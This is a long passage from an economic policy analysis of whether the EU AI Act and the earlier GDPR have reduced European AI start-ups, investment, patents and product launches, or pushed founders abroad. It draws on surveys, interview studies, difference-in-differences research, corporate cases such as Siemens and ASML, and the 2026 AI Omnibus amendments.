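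The questions covered EU and national rules of every kind. Electron Libre's *For tech startups, the European Single Market remains largely a fiction* describes the answers as a complaint more about differences between countries than about the amount of regulation. That fits the 58% who put off entering another EU market, since a founder in Amsterdam already has to follow EU law at home.

Another 24% had either moved their headquarters or were considering it, mainly because of regulation. The complaint predates the AI Act. In a 2022 survey of nearly 200 users of the payments company Stripe, more than 30% of EU start-ups had considered starting up elsewhere because of regulation, according to the Irish Examiner's *EU start-ups battle with 'unnecessary friction'*. The questions differ too much to show that the share has fallen since then, but the results give no sign of a rise.

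### Fifteen interviews

Interviews are better at showing how a rule causes a cost. Hacker and colleagues interviewed 15 companies and civil society groups in September and October 2025 and held a workshop with 15 participants. The German AI Association, an industry group that also helped with the 2022 survey, supported the work. The researchers chose participants for variety, so percentages based on their answers would be misleading.

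Most of the companies supported the Act's aims but found it hard to apply. The forklift maker Jungheinrich would have preferred just to register its AI, and complained about writing "20 or 50 required documents" and keeping them up to date. Other companies described customers who were afraid to buy AI, or who wanted a promise that a product would meet all future legal requirements. Estimates of hours and wages don't include the time salespeople spend on these conversations.

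Empion, which sells hiring software and so resembles the start-up in the example above, had begun preparing early. Its head of research, Maria Zerhusen, called the requirements "by no means unfeasible" and said documentation was already part of good engineering. She also said that compliance was "virtually impossible" for smaller companies, and that firms that took the law seriously were at a disadvantage to those that ignored it. Both views can be right, because Empion had already done much of the work.

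Experience with other regulation also made compliance much easier. The online bank N26 estimated that the Act's conformity assessment overlapped by about 90% with German banking rules it already followed, and it wanted to avoid documenting the same work twice. At Tiplu, which makes medical software, the head of compliance thought human oversight was the only really new requirement. A young company without that experience has to pay people who have it. Julia Hoxha, who runs the health technology company Zana, said that a start-up in a high-risk field "has to hire both the CTO and the regulatory officer from day one".

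## Whether AI startups and investment fell because of the rules

Surveys record how founders think the rules have harmed them. To find out whether Europe has fewer AI start-ups or less investment because of the rules, economists have to estimate what would have happened without them. They can't observe that, so they use other countries, industries or years for comparison, and their estimate depends heavily on which comparison they choose.

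### Comparing two changes

The usual method, difference-in-differences, compares the change where a law applies with the change where it does not. For example, founders might start 100 AI companies in the EU and 100 in the US in the year before a new EU law, then 120 in the EU and 150 in the US three years later. The EU number has grown by 20% and the US number by 50%, so the estimated effect of the law is minus 30 percentage points. Someone who looked only at the EU would conclude that the law did no harm, because the number of start-ups there rose.

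The estimate assumes that without the law the EU would have grown as fast as the US, an assumption economists call parallel trends. But an American boom unrelated to the law may have added 20 points to US growth. If so, the US would have grown by 30% without the boom, and the estimated effect of the law shrinks to minus 10 points. The law would then have reduced the number of companies in Europe from 130 to 120, or by about 8%. The first estimate implied a reduction from 150 to 120, or 20%.

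The method also assumes that the law does not affect the comparison group. Johnson (2023) warned in *Economic research on privacy regulation* that this is a problem for research on the GDPR, because the law covers foreign companies with European customers and some of them apply its standards worldwide. The AI Act also covers foreign companies that sell in the EU. If it slows American start-ups too, a comparison with the US understates the harm. Relocation makes the comparison overstate it. If five founders each start a company in California instead of Europe, the EU count falls by five and the US count rises by five, so the estimated loss is ten companies although Europe lost only five.

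### AI start-ups after the 2021 proposal

Two students at an engineering school in Milan applied this method to the AI Act in a thesis completed in December 2025. Using data on more than 55,000 AI start-ups founded between 2005 and 2023 in the Crunchbase company database, they compared the EU with the US before and after April 2021, when the Commission proposed the law. They found a statistically significant decline in the formation of EU start-ups relative to American ones. The result held when they repeated the analysis in several ways with different assumptions or data. They also ran analyses that accounted for the rest of the world and the GDPR. They concluded that uncertainty and expected compliance costs can temporarily discourage founders.

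This thesis supports Fouquet's warning about entrepreneurs more directly than any survey does, but it has had less scrutiny than a journal article. Its data stop before the Act entered into force, so they can only show how founders reacted to a law they expected.

About two-fifths of the period after the proposal falls in the boom that followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2025) found that once generative AI spread, industries whose tasks it could do had 20% more start-up formation than less exposed industries. A growing share of the new companies sold AI products. An equally strong boom everywhere would cancel out in the comparison, but US founders may well have gained more because the US had most of the leading model developers and far more venture capital. As in the invented example, a stronger American boom would make the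 AI Act look more harmful than it was.

The comparison with the rest of the world helps somewhat, because a boom confined to the US should not open a gap between Europe and everyone else. A stronger test would use only the 19 months between the proposal and ChatGPT's release. If the EU was already falling behind in those months, the ChatGPT boom could not explain it, but the 2021 surge in American venture capital still could.

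Another reason for caution is that the students found the GDPR had only a slight and temporary effect on AI start-ups when it began to apply in 2018. The GDPR placed binding duties on founders and let regulators fine them, while the AI Act in 2021 was a draft that lawmakers could still change. Founders may have feared a law aimed at AI more than one aimed at data. Something else may also have affected European AI after 2021 and been mistaken for an effect of the Act. Comparing start-ups in high-risk uses with the rest would help separate these explanations.

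### Patents

The main evidence against Fouquet's claim comes from *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026), a discussion paper published by a research centre at the London School of Economics. It counts applications to the European Patent Office in three fields that EU law had recently targeted: privacy, green technology and AI. AI applications from the EU were 97.9% higher in 2021 than their 2016 to 2020 average, compared with rises of 78.6% for the US and 102.3% for the rest of the world. By the paper's figures, Britain, which is outside the AI Act, also did worse than the EU.

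They conclude that the popular belief that regulation slows innovation "finds no empirical support". Their data are too limited to justify that conclusion for the AI Act. They cover only one year after the proposal, and the research behind applications filed in 2021 mostly began earlier. AI patenting was also growing fast between 2016 and 2020, so much of the increase over the average for those five years had probably happened before the draft was published.

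Tomić and Dragičević also point out that the number of AI patents did not fall. As in the invented example, that does not rule out harm.

The paper also used a more careful method called synthetic control. Instead of using the US alone, it compared the EU with a blend of countries whose share of AI patents had moved like Europe's before 2021. The blend was half American, with the rest from Britain, South Korea and Switzerland. The EU then did 3.8 percentage points better than the blend. To test whether chance could explain this, the paper repeated the comparison as if each of eleven other countries had proposed the law. The EU ranked seventh out of twelve, so the result gives no good evidence of either harm or benefit.

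The EU also paired the AI Act with public money, through research funding and the Chips Act, a €43 billion programme for semiconductors. Tomić and Dragičević found that regulation and industrial policy moved together so closely that they could not separate the effects of one from the other. If the money encouraged patents and the rules discouraged them, the number of patents might hardly change.

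Their estimate that regulation explains about 2% of the gap between EU and US research spending does not measure the effect of the AI Act. It uses an OECD index of how strictly countries regulate product markets in general, and it covers 2005 to 2023, before the Act took effect. It does give reason to doubt that general product-market regulation explains Europe's long-standing weakness in research. Patent data can also miss effects on start-ups, because people can found a company, or decide not to, without filing a patent.

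### AI in medical devices

Graham and Nur Akcan (2026), in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, studied healthcare, where the Act's duties will be heavy. They examined six years of data, from before and after the law was announced, on approvals of medical devices that use AI, new patents for such products, and venture capital for small healthcare AI companies. Their sources included the American device regulator (the FDA), a register of health AI products, the UN's patent database and the OECD.

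The analysis found no sustained, statistically significant change in approvals or patents. The exception was the OECD funding data, in which the averages for EU and non-EU countries differed. The law did not necessarily cause that difference, since European companies were raising less than American ones long before 2021.

The result on approvals is evidence against the strongest predictions, such as a sudden collapse in the number of devices reaching patients. It is less informative about moderate harm, because a before-and-after comparison can't separate the law's effect from the effects of other events in the same period. The EU's new medical device regulation began to apply in May 2021, a month after the Commission proposed the AI Act, and made approval harder for many products. The pandemic was disrupting hospitals at the same time, and the technology was improving. If better technology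 would have raised approvals by 30% and the AI Act reduced that increase to 10%, the data would show only the 10% rise.

Small numbers also make an effect easy to miss. If 40 devices a year would normally win approval, a law that stops four of them reduces approvals by 10%, but the total could easily vary by more than that from year to year by chance. Devices also take years to develop, so one approved in 2022 was probably well under way before the announcement. The companies most likely to be deterred would not have had a product ready for approval until later.

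### Venture investment after the GDPR

The GDPR has been in force since 2018, long enough for economists to study its effects. It is the closest precedent for the AI Act, and studies of it provide the best-known evidence that an EU digital law reduced investment.

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared technology start-ups in the EU and the US from July 2017 to September 2018. Relative to US start-ups, EU start-ups had 17.6% fewer deals per week after the GDPR took effect in May 2018, and their average deal was 39.6% smaller. The evidence covers only four months under the law, when companies and investors were still working out what it required.

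The published version used data from January 2014 to April 2019 and put the fall in monthly deals at 26.1%. According to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), the fall was larger in places where one would expect the law to hurt most:

| EU start-ups compared with American ones | Fall in monthly deals |
|---|---|
| All technology start-ups | 26.1% |
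| Companies up to three years old | 30.3% |
| Companies that rely more on data | about 31% |
| Early-stage deals | 34% |

This pattern strengthens the case for a real effect, because a general slump in Europe would not obviously hit data companies harder than others. But all of the estimates depend on American start-ups being a good guide to how European ones would have done without the GDPR. Young companies that rely heavily on data, the kind most exposed to the GDPR, were also well placed to gain from any American technology boom.

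Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment*, then separated investors by location. Relative to comparable American deals, deals with investors from outside the EU fell by 22.2%, those with investors from another EU country by 15.8%, and those with investors from the start-up's own country by 12.1%. They suggested that local investors knew more than foreign ones about how regulators would enforce the law and what compliance would cost.

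Later versions have narrowed the finding. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) summarises an analysis of 97,717 deals from 2014 to 2019. It found that EU deals led by American investors fell by 21%, and the amount invested by 13%, at a cost of about $1.6 billion a year. But it found no statistically significant fall in deals by EU investors, and the American pullback eased over time. Part of the change was in how American investors took part, because they joined more deals as junior partners of European funds.

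The latest version, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), uses a triple-difference design. It tests whether the gap between data-intensive industries and other industries changed more in Europe than in the US. This removes the effect of an American boom that lifted all technology companies equally. In the exposed European industries, funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2%. That is a good deal smaller than a 26.1% fall across European technology, and it covers only one kind of round, but it is harder to attribute to causes other than the rules.

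Some start-ups attracted more investment after the GDPR. Investment in European companies working on privacy and data security rose by 50%, according to IAPP's *Academic report*. Wagman said this could help offset declines elsewhere in the long term. The AI Act could similarly create customers for companies that test AI systems for bias or prepare technical documentation. A count of all AI start-ups would include these companies.

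### Apps that disappeared

The most dramatic estimates of GDPR's effects concern mobile apps. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that the law drove out about a third of available apps when it took effect, and that the entry of new apps fell by 47.2%.

The apps that left mattered least, because most had few users. A developer with a hundred downloads may have decided that a privacy policy was not worth writing. The drop in new apps is more worrying, because Janßen and colleagues found that the number reaching 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. Developers evidently could not tell in advance which ideas would succeed, so a law that discouraged unpromising ones also discouraged some that people would have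 used. Venture investors face the same problem when they choose which startups to fund.

Janßen and colleagues used a model of the app market to estimate that users' long-run loss was about a third of the benefit they got from apps. They acknowledge that this estimate leaves out any value people place on better privacy. The estimate also assumes that the fall in new apps was permanent and that the GDPR caused it.

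The second assumption is questionable because the study has no group of apps that the law didn't affect, since developers all over the world had European users. Janßen and colleagues show that entry also fell in Apple's store, so a change in Google's own policies is unlikely to have been the cause. But a market already full of torch, calculator and to-do list apps might have attracted fewer new ones on both platforms anyway.

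Entry started to fall before May 2018. Janßen and colleagues expected this, since a developer who knows that costs are about to rise has less reason to start. They also surveyed 650 German app developers in 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These answers show that the law drove out some apps, but they do not confirm that entry fell by half. The survey missed developers who had already given up, so the effect may have been larger than the answers suggest.

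Their raw data undercount recent apps, a problem that also affects counts of AI start-ups. They saw only 44% of apps in the quarter the apps came out and found many others later through Google's recommendations, so in a simple count, recent quarters always seem to have fewer new apps. They corrected for this by giving every quarter's apps the same amount of time to turn up. Start-up databases also add some companies late, often when the companies first raise money. If European founders take longer than American ones to do so, the most recent years will show a European decline that later additions partly erase.

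### How much of this carries over to AI

A few researchers have studied the GDPR's effect on other kinds of innovation. Marginal Revolution's *GDPR is worse than you had thought* (2025) describes a study by economists that compared drug companies that had relied heavily on European sites for clinical trials with companies that had not. The more exposed companies started fewer trials and enrolled fewer patients. Partnerships between companies also declined, mainly among younger ones. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between continents, because it compares companies by how exposed they were to the law.

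Medical AI start-ups need patient data and hospital partners, so the result is relevant to them. The newsletter Silicon Continent argues more broadly that the GDPR has held back European AI by making it more expensive to store and process training data. It cites research finding that EU companies stored 26% less data than American ones two years after the law took effect. The GDPR was partly meant to reduce data storage, so this figure alone does not show that AI suffered.

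*The Impact of the GDPR on AI Innovation* (Rydfors, 2025), a student thesis at Lund University, compared AI patents in Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands with those in Canada and Israel from 2011 to 2021. It found that the GDPR had no statistically significant effect on the number of patents, and it found no shift towards techniques that need less data. The effect on patents in privacy technology is also disputed. Tomić and Dragičević found that these grew by 22.6% in the EU after the GDPR and by 47.4% in the US, but that "high-quality" patents grew faster in the EU, by 70.9% against 44.2%.

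Their test of quality is doubtful because it counts only patents with applicants from several countries or inventors from at least three. A team from Aachen, Liège and Maastricht passes, though the cities are less than an hour's drive apart, while a team from Boston, Austin and Seattle does not. The test may be measuring cross-border cooperation, which is much easier to arrange in Europe. Johnson's review, which covers far more studies, concluded that the evidence on innovation is more mixed than the evidence on investment.

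The two laws also affect companies differently. The GDPR applies to nearly every company that has customers, and it can reduce revenue as well as raise costs. In the survey of German developers, 38% of those who relied on advertising said they earned less. The AI Act does not restrict advertising, and most AI start-ups have few duties under it. Its average effect on start-ups should therefore be smaller than the GDPR's, although the AI Act could hurt a maker of hiring software more than the GDPR did.

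Foreign investors' caution probably does carry over from the GDPR to the AI rules. An American fund will understand a French AI authority no better than it understood a French data protection authority in 2018. European AI start-ups are vulnerable to this caution because they depend on American money for their large funding rounds. Experience with the GDPR also suggests that the caution fades as investors learn the rules or find European partners who already know them.

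Jia and colleagues warned in 2021 that their results are difficult to generalise to other data laws, let alone to AI. According to the OECD, EU start-ups raised $15.8 billion in AI venture capital in 2025, against $194 billion in the US. If the AI Act had cut the EU total by 26%, an effect the size of the one Jia and colleagues found, EU start-ups would have raised about $21.4 billion without it. The difference would be a serious loss for European founders, but it would account for only about 3% of the gap with the US.

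The biggest effect could also be still to come. In the journal version of their study, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, Jia and colleagues found that investment reacted far less when the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016 than when it took effect in 2018. If investors behave the same way again, we can learn little about the effect of the high-risk duties from the years since 2021. The large effect that the Milan thesis attributes to the mere proposal of the AI Act is also somewhat surprising given this pattern. App developers, however, cut back well before the GDPR applied.

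### What data after December 2027 could show

The AI Omnibus moved the start of the high-risk duties for uses such as hiring and credit scoring to December 2027. From then on, economists will be able to compare AI companies that have those duties with companies that don't, in both Europe and the US.

Here is how it might look, with invented figures for the growth in new companies between 2026 and 2029:

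| New AI start-ups | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring and credit software | +10% | +50% |
| AI products with few duties | +40% | +60% |
| Difference | −30 points | −10 points |

The simple comparison gives an effect of minus 40 points for hiring and credit software. But AI products with few duties also grew 20 points more slowly in Europe than in America, which the high-risk rules cannot easily explain. Subtracting that gap leaves an effect of minus 20 points. Jin and colleagues used the same triple-difference method for the GDPR. It would remove the effect of an American AI boom if the boom lifted both kinds of company equally.

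Founders who changed their plans could account for some of those 20 points. A founder who switches from software that ranks job applicants to software that schedules their interviews makes one group smaller and the other larger, but Europe still has the same number of companies. Whether that counts as harm depends on who would have benefited from the ranking software and how much it would have been worth to them.

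The staggered timetable allows a second comparison within Europe. Parliament and the Council proposed 2 August 2028 as the start date for high-risk AI in medical devices, according to Browne Jacobson's *EU AI Act application for high-risk AI medical devices delayed* (2026). For the eight months before then, the rules would apply to hiring software but not yet to medical software. But investors would know both dates in advance, so they might treat the two kinds of company much the same.

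A rush to launch could distort the first results. High-risk systems already on sale when the duties begin are generally exempt until their makers change the design significantly. Companies therefore have a reason to release products in the autumn of 2027, and launches may drop sharply the following spring even if the rules deter nobody. Researchers would have to compare a couple of years on either side of the date the duties begin.

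Counting companies and deals would also be more reliable than adding up euros. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) reports that IT infrastructure appears to have received 65% of European AI venture capital in 2025, but most of that came from investors in a single country. Among EU member states alone, the share was about 28%. Similarly, one very large funding round in Paris could make the AI Act look successful that year, and harmful the next if no similar round followed.

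Counting companies also has limits, because few start-ups work in any one high-risk area. If about 60 new companies a year make AI hiring software in the EU, chance alone could easily move the total between 45 and 75. A 10% fall caused by the law would be six companies, too few to distinguish from chance in a single year. Economists would have to combine several high-risk uses and several years of data, and wait for companies that are slow to appear in the databases. A convincing answer is therefore unlikely before about 2030, and postponing the rules again would delay it further.

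## Whether founders, companies and products leave Europe

When people say that AI is leaving Europe, they may mean that a founder moves to San Francisco, or that a company in Tallinn moves its legal seat to Delaware while its engineers stay. They may also mean that a German manufacturer spends its AI budget in America, or that an American company keeps a product off the European market. Fouquet's warning about lost entrepreneurs concerns the first two cases. The other two have more to do with his claim that the rules harm AI development.

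### How many start-ups move

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre estimate that 3.3% to 4.3% of European start-ups with venture capital relocate, compared with 0.3% to 0.5% of similar start-ups without it (Domnick, Compano and colleagues, 2026, *New evidence on startup relocation*). They studied almost 17,000 venture-backed companies, according to Science|Business, so the lower estimate means about 560 moves. Almost three-quarters of those that moved went to the United States and 7% went to Britain.

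About 97% of these companies keep some operations in their home country, which implies that fewer than 20 of the 560 closed everything there. About a quarter of the chief executives also stay behind. Michiel Scheffer, who heads the EU's main fund for innovative start-ups, told Science|Business that there were "a lot of urban legends" about start-ups leaving.

However, the most successful companies are much more likely to leave. The European Investment Bank's *Drivers of relocation by innovative EU startups and scaleups* (2026) cites research showing that nearly 30% of European "unicorns" (start-ups worth more than $1 billion) moved their headquarters between 2008 and 2021. A low overall relocation rate can therefore still mean a large loss. But the Commission only proposed the AI Act in 2021, so the Act explains almost none of those departures.

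Relocation rates also vary widely between countries that have the same EU laws. The rate is 14.9% in Romania and 8.8% in Bulgaria, but only 1.9% in Italy and Spain. The AI Act might raise all these rates a little, but it can't explain why a Romanian start-up is nearly eight times as likely to leave as a Spanish one. Romania's smaller home market and fewer local investors are more likely reasons.

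Atomico's *State of European Tech 2025* (2025) reports that the share of European AI founders who build their companies in Europe rose from 74% to 81%, the opposite of what one would expect if Fouquet were right. But Atomico counts Britain as part of Europe, so a founder who left Berlin for London would still count as staying. It is also unclear whether the 74% dates from 2016 or 2024. If it dates from 2016, the share could have peaked before the EU adopted the AI Act and since fallen to 81%.

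Experienced European founders have become more likely to base their companies in the United States. Atomico looked at Europeans who had already founded a company, held a top job at a leading technology company or raised a lot of money. Of those who started a company in 2016, 10% had their headquarters in the United States, compared with 18% of those who started one in 2025. This is the best evidence in the relocation data for Fouquet's warning, because investors most want to back these founders. But the figures cover technology companies of every kind, and Atomico says founders choose America because setting up a company there is faster and cheaper, and American customers and investors are easier to reach.

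### Why they move

Many start-ups move through a "flip". For example, the founders of an Estonian company set up a new company in Delaware, and the shareholders swap their Estonian shares for shares in it. The Estonian company becomes a subsidiary, and its engineers may not notice any difference. A flip gives the company a legal form that American investors know, but it does not free the company from the AI Act if it still has European customers.

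Some investors insist that companies move out of the EU. The European Investment Bank drew up a list of 440 companies, most of which had left the EU, and obtained 71 usable interviews. Eleven companies said that investors had explicitly asked them to move. Others moved because they expected investors to ask. The Californian start-up programme Y Combinator, for example, invests only in companies based in the United States, Canada, Singapore or the Cayman Islands.

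The founders in these interviews gave access to markets and funding as their main reasons for leaving, but many also complained about regulation. According to the study, many see the AI Act as slowing experiments and adding compliance work when a start-up most needs speed. That supports Fouquet's claim, although the Act exempts most testing before a product goes on sale, so some founders may think it is stricter than it is. The founders also complained about monthly tax filing in Germany, notaries and the difficulty of dismissing staff, which are mainly matters of national law.

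It is hard to blame the AI Act for these moves, because the companies relocated between 2010 and 2024 and the Act was in force for only the last five months of that period. The Act may still discourage them from coming back. The study also did not include comparable interviews with companies that stayed, which may dislike the same rules just as much. The bank warns that the sample is not representative.

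The payments company Stripe surveyed 200 EU founders and found that 36% had considered setting up elsewhere, according to Europe Data's *36% of startup founders have considered moving outside the EU* (2026). Those founders gave regulation as the main reason, but that category covers far more than the AI Act.

Founders in other surveys put different reasons first. *'Europtimism' clashes with 1 in 3 founders wanting out* (Dembinski, 2026) describes a survey of 750 founders and investors by Norrsken, which backs companies working on problems such as climate change. One in three founders had considered moving their company out of Europe in the past year, and 15% of all founders had considered it seriously. Many blamed high energy costs, which would matter more to a company making jet fuel from electricity than to one selling hiring software. The founders' top request to policymakers was a genuine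 single market.

Atomico's 2025 survey is more useful because it separates founders who moved from those who only thought about it. According to Sifted's *10 key findings from Atomico's State of European Tech report* (2025), 15% had moved their headquarters to another country and 42% had considered moving but stayed, so surveys of intentions greatly overstate departures. About half of those who moved gave access to capital as a main reason, and around 40% mentioned customers. When Atomico asked about barriers to building a technology company in Europe, data and AI regulation came fifth, behind market fragmentation, taxation, access to capital markets and employment law.

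Founders often ask for several changes at once. *Tech founders worth €100bn tell Europe to get its sh*t together* (Butcher, 2026) reports on a declaration that more than 40 European founders presented in Helsinki in November 2026. They wanted more European capital for start-ups, a single EU company form and lighter regulation for small businesses. Johannes Reck, who co-founded the travel company GetYourGuide, wanted the EU to scale back the AI Act. He also warned that young people would "start voting with their feet", which is very close to Fouquet's warning. But Reck was talking about governments that protect established interests, and he blamed notaries and trade unions for blocking the EU company form.

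### Companies that grew in Europe

Mistral stayed in Paris and Lovable stayed in Sweden. Mistral is the more informative example because general-purpose models are among the few AI products that already had significant duties under the AI Act in 2025, while Lovable sells coding tools, which carry few duties. A month after the duties on general-purpose models began, Mistral raised €1.7 billion in the largest European funding round of the year up to then, so the Act evidently did not prevent it from attracting capital.

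Both companies wanted a pause in the rules, so founders can find a law annoying without leaving because of it. Neither example shows how many similar companies would exist under lighter rules. A founder who gave up in 2023 because of the Act would not appear in a list of European successes or in the relocation figures.

The United States also attracted European founders before the AI Act. Asparuh Koev co-founded Transmetrics, a Bulgarian company that uses AI to plan freight transport, in 2013. He told DW that the most common advice at the time was to go to the United States. Transmetrics stayed in Sofia, and by 2024 it had 45 employees and a turnover of about €2 million. In DW's *Europe's AI bosses sound warning on soaring compliance costs* (2024), the head of the trade association DigitalEurope blamed compliance costs for the loss of Europe's most valuable start-ups, but the two founders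 who talked about moving to America stressed funding.

Some people also move to Europe. Atomico's *Tech founders and talent want to build in Europe. Let's empower them* (2026) mentions Yann LeCun, who returned to France from the San Francisco area, and Maryanne Caughey, a former executive at the software company Notion, who moved to Sweden to join Lovable. Atomico invests in European start-ups and has picked encouraging examples, but they show that some people who could work elsewhere choose the EU while its AI rules are in force. LeCun later signed the November call for more public money and lighter digital rules.

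### Siemens's €1 billion

Roland Busch, the chief executive of Siemens and one of the seven who signed the May opinion piece with Fouquet, gave the most specific warning about investment. At the Hanover trade fair in April 2026, he told Bloomberg that most of Siemens's €1 billion investment in industrial AI would go to the United States because of Europe's regulatory burden. Siemens would also prioritise the United States and China if the EU did not change its rules, according to The Star's *Siemens warns EU over restrictive rules* (2026).

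Busch was talking about new investment, and Siemens was not threatening to close its European factories or move its headquarters from Munich. It had already announced the €1 billion. In a press release on the day of the interview, Siemens (2026) presented an AI agent for automation engineers as the latest result of that investment.

Busch said both the AI Act and the Data Act "miss the mark" by treating industrial AI like consumer applications. Busch's complaint about the AI Act was a common one, that it overlaps with product law, in this case the Machinery Regulation. Busch's angriest remark was that treating data from machines in the same way as personal data was "complete nonsense".

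Siemens (2026) also focused mainly on data law in a June 2026 position paper, arguing that the Data Act "cripples Europe's Industrial AI". If a factory owner has a right to the data from a Siemens machine, Siemens has less control over data it could use to develop and sell AI services, which may well make those services less profitable. But the owner could pass the same data to an AI start-up that might otherwise never get it. Markeviciute notes in *Can Europe keep its industrial champions in the AI era?* that large manufacturers hesitate to share data with smaller companies even when they don't plan to use it themselves. Changing the Data Act as Siemens wants could therefore hurt some of the entrepreneurs Fouquet is worried about.

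Siemens has other reasons to invest in America. Markeviciute, who generally sympathises with the industry's complaints, mentions American tax cuts for domestic manufacturers and the threat of tariffs on imports. The US government's list of foreign investments includes $285 million from Siemens for manufacturing and AI data centres, though it is unclear whether Siemens had planned this anyway. Siemens also has reasons to invest in China. An analysis by the research firm Forrester, quoted in All About Industries, called China "central" to Siemens's AI strategy. Forrester based this on a summit that Siemens held in Beijing a few weeks before the Hanover fair.

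The investment Europe loses because of its rules is therefore only the part of Siemens's American spending that would have stayed in Europe under lighter rules. Suppose Siemens spends €700 million of the €1 billion in the United States, but would have spent €600 million there under lighter European rules. The rules would then have cost Europe €100 million of investment. Busch did not say how Siemens would have divided the money without the AI Act, and the company may not have worked it out.

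Moving the work would not exempt anything Siemens sells in Europe from EU requirements. But Siemens, like a Californian start-up, could sell to American factories first, learn from their data and deal with those requirements later.

The AI Omnibus gives some indication of how much the AI Act mattered. In May, negotiators agreed to exclude machinery from the Act, following calls from companies including Siemens and ASML, according to a news report on Stockopedia. If the Act's overlap with machinery law was the main obstacle, Siemens should now plan to spend more of the money in Europe. But Busch was still complaining in August. trend.at's *Siemens-Chef warnt vor zu viel Regulierung bei KI* (2026) quotes him as saying that a law like the AI Act or the Data Act takes perhaps two years to pass, and that AI models may advance six or eight times in that period. The AI Act took more than three years,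 which strengthens his point. Exempting machinery does not address this complaint about the speed of lawmaking.

In November Busch again warned about European regulation, though Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Siemens-Chef zum KI-Wettkampf* (2026) also reports that he sees industrial AI as the opportunity of the century for Germany and Europe. A breakdown of Siemens's AI spending by country, before and after the Omnibus, would be much better evidence than more interviews.

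### ASML's own threats to grow elsewhere

ASML made a similar threat before Fouquet took over. In early 2024 Peter Wennink, then its chief executive, warned that the company would grow elsewhere if it could not grow in the Netherlands. His main complaint was that the Dutch parliament wanted to reduce a tax break for skilled migrants and limit the number of foreign students, although ASML depends heavily on engineers from abroad. The Eindhoven region was also short of housing, transport links and grid capacity.

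In March 2024 the Dutch government responded with Project Beethoven, a €2.5 billion plan to improve housing, transport, technical education and the power grid around Eindhoven. The complaints that led to the plan did not include AI rules, even though the European Parliament approved the AI Act that same month.

When Fouquet told The Economist in March 2025 that Europe's champions might leave, he wasn't talking about AI rules either. IO+'s *Fouquet warns* (2025) discusses the warning in terms of foreign subsidies and the protection of European chip companies. In van Gerven's view, leaving had never been realistic for a company with such a large European supply chain, and ASML had all but committed itself to expanding near Eindhoven after the Dutch package. Fouquet said on Dutch television that the likelihood of staying was "extremely high".

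ASML began complaining publicly about AI rules only later in 2025, with the "Stop the Clock" letter in July and Dassen's criticism in October. The complaint may still be sincere, since ASML's investment in Mistral that September gave it more reason to follow AI law. But ASML's past threats to expand abroad don't support the idea that AI rules drive companies away.

After threatening to move, ASML got €2.5 billion of public investment in its region without moving anything, so the heads of other large companies have reason to make similar threats whether or not they would carry them out. A founder with ten employees doesn't have that bargaining power. If the rules make her leave, she will probably do so without giving an interview or being offered a government package, and her departure will show up only in the kind of data that Domnick and colleagues collect.

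### Siri and the Digital Markets Act

In 2026 Apple decided not to launch Siri AI, the new version of its voice assistant, in the EU. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, was asked about this at the Web Summit in Rio de Janeiro. According to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026), she called it Apple's "own decision" and said "nothing" in the Digital Markets Act stopped the company from bringing new products to Europe.

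The dispute is over the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, not the AI Act. The law requires Apple to give other companies' products access to the iPhone functions that its own services use. An assistant that can read messages, open apps and act on what is on the screen uses many such functions, and Apple might have to let a rival assistant from OpenAI or Mistral use them too. In June 2024, Apple delayed three features in the EU, including Apple Intelligence, arguing that opening up its products in this way could put users' privacy and security at risk.

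The law can make Siri AI harder to launch, as Apple says, without forbidding it, as Virkkunen says. Apple could build secure access for rivals first, which takes time, or launch at once and risk an investigation. It also has a commercial reason to keep these functions to itself. The 2024 delay was temporary for Apple Intelligence, which reached European iPhones in the spring of 2025.

European consumers lose out when a product arrives late, as do developers who want to build on it. But the same law could help a European company that makes a rival assistant by giving it access to iPhones, which Apple might otherwise refuse. The founders who presented the Helsinki declaration wanted the EU to cut regulation for small companies but keep enforcing competition rules, such as the law behind the Siri dispute, against large technology companies.

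Threats to withdraw over the AI Act itself have proved less serious. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the planned law, but it still sells ChatGPT there. Meta did withhold an advanced version of its Llama model from the EU in 2024, but it blamed the unpredictability of European regulation in general.

Withholding a model could harm European start-ups more than withholding an assistant, because many of them build their products on American models. Koev worried that Transmetrics would have to work with older models while American competitors used the latest ones to win European customers. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, who used to work at Meta, described some people's hope that European developers would fill the gap as a "make-believe" scenario, since a small company could hardly manage rules that Meta's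 lawyers could not.

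## How far the 2026 amendments met the complaint

EU lawmakers eased the AI Act in July 2026 without scrapping or revamping it, the two options Fouquet had proposed to Reuters. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties, lightened some of them for smaller companies and moved machinery under a separate law. It also added two bans and left the duties on general-purpose models unchanged. Negotiators had reached their deal on 7 May, before Reuters published its interview with Fouquet, so he was asking for more than a delay.

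### How the AI Omnibus came about

The European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) on 19 November 2025, four and a half months after industry's "Stop the Clock" letter. Fazlioglu notes in *Rewriting the rules of AI* that Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, took less than six months to agree on it. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The EU's Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties for hiring software and similar products would have begun.

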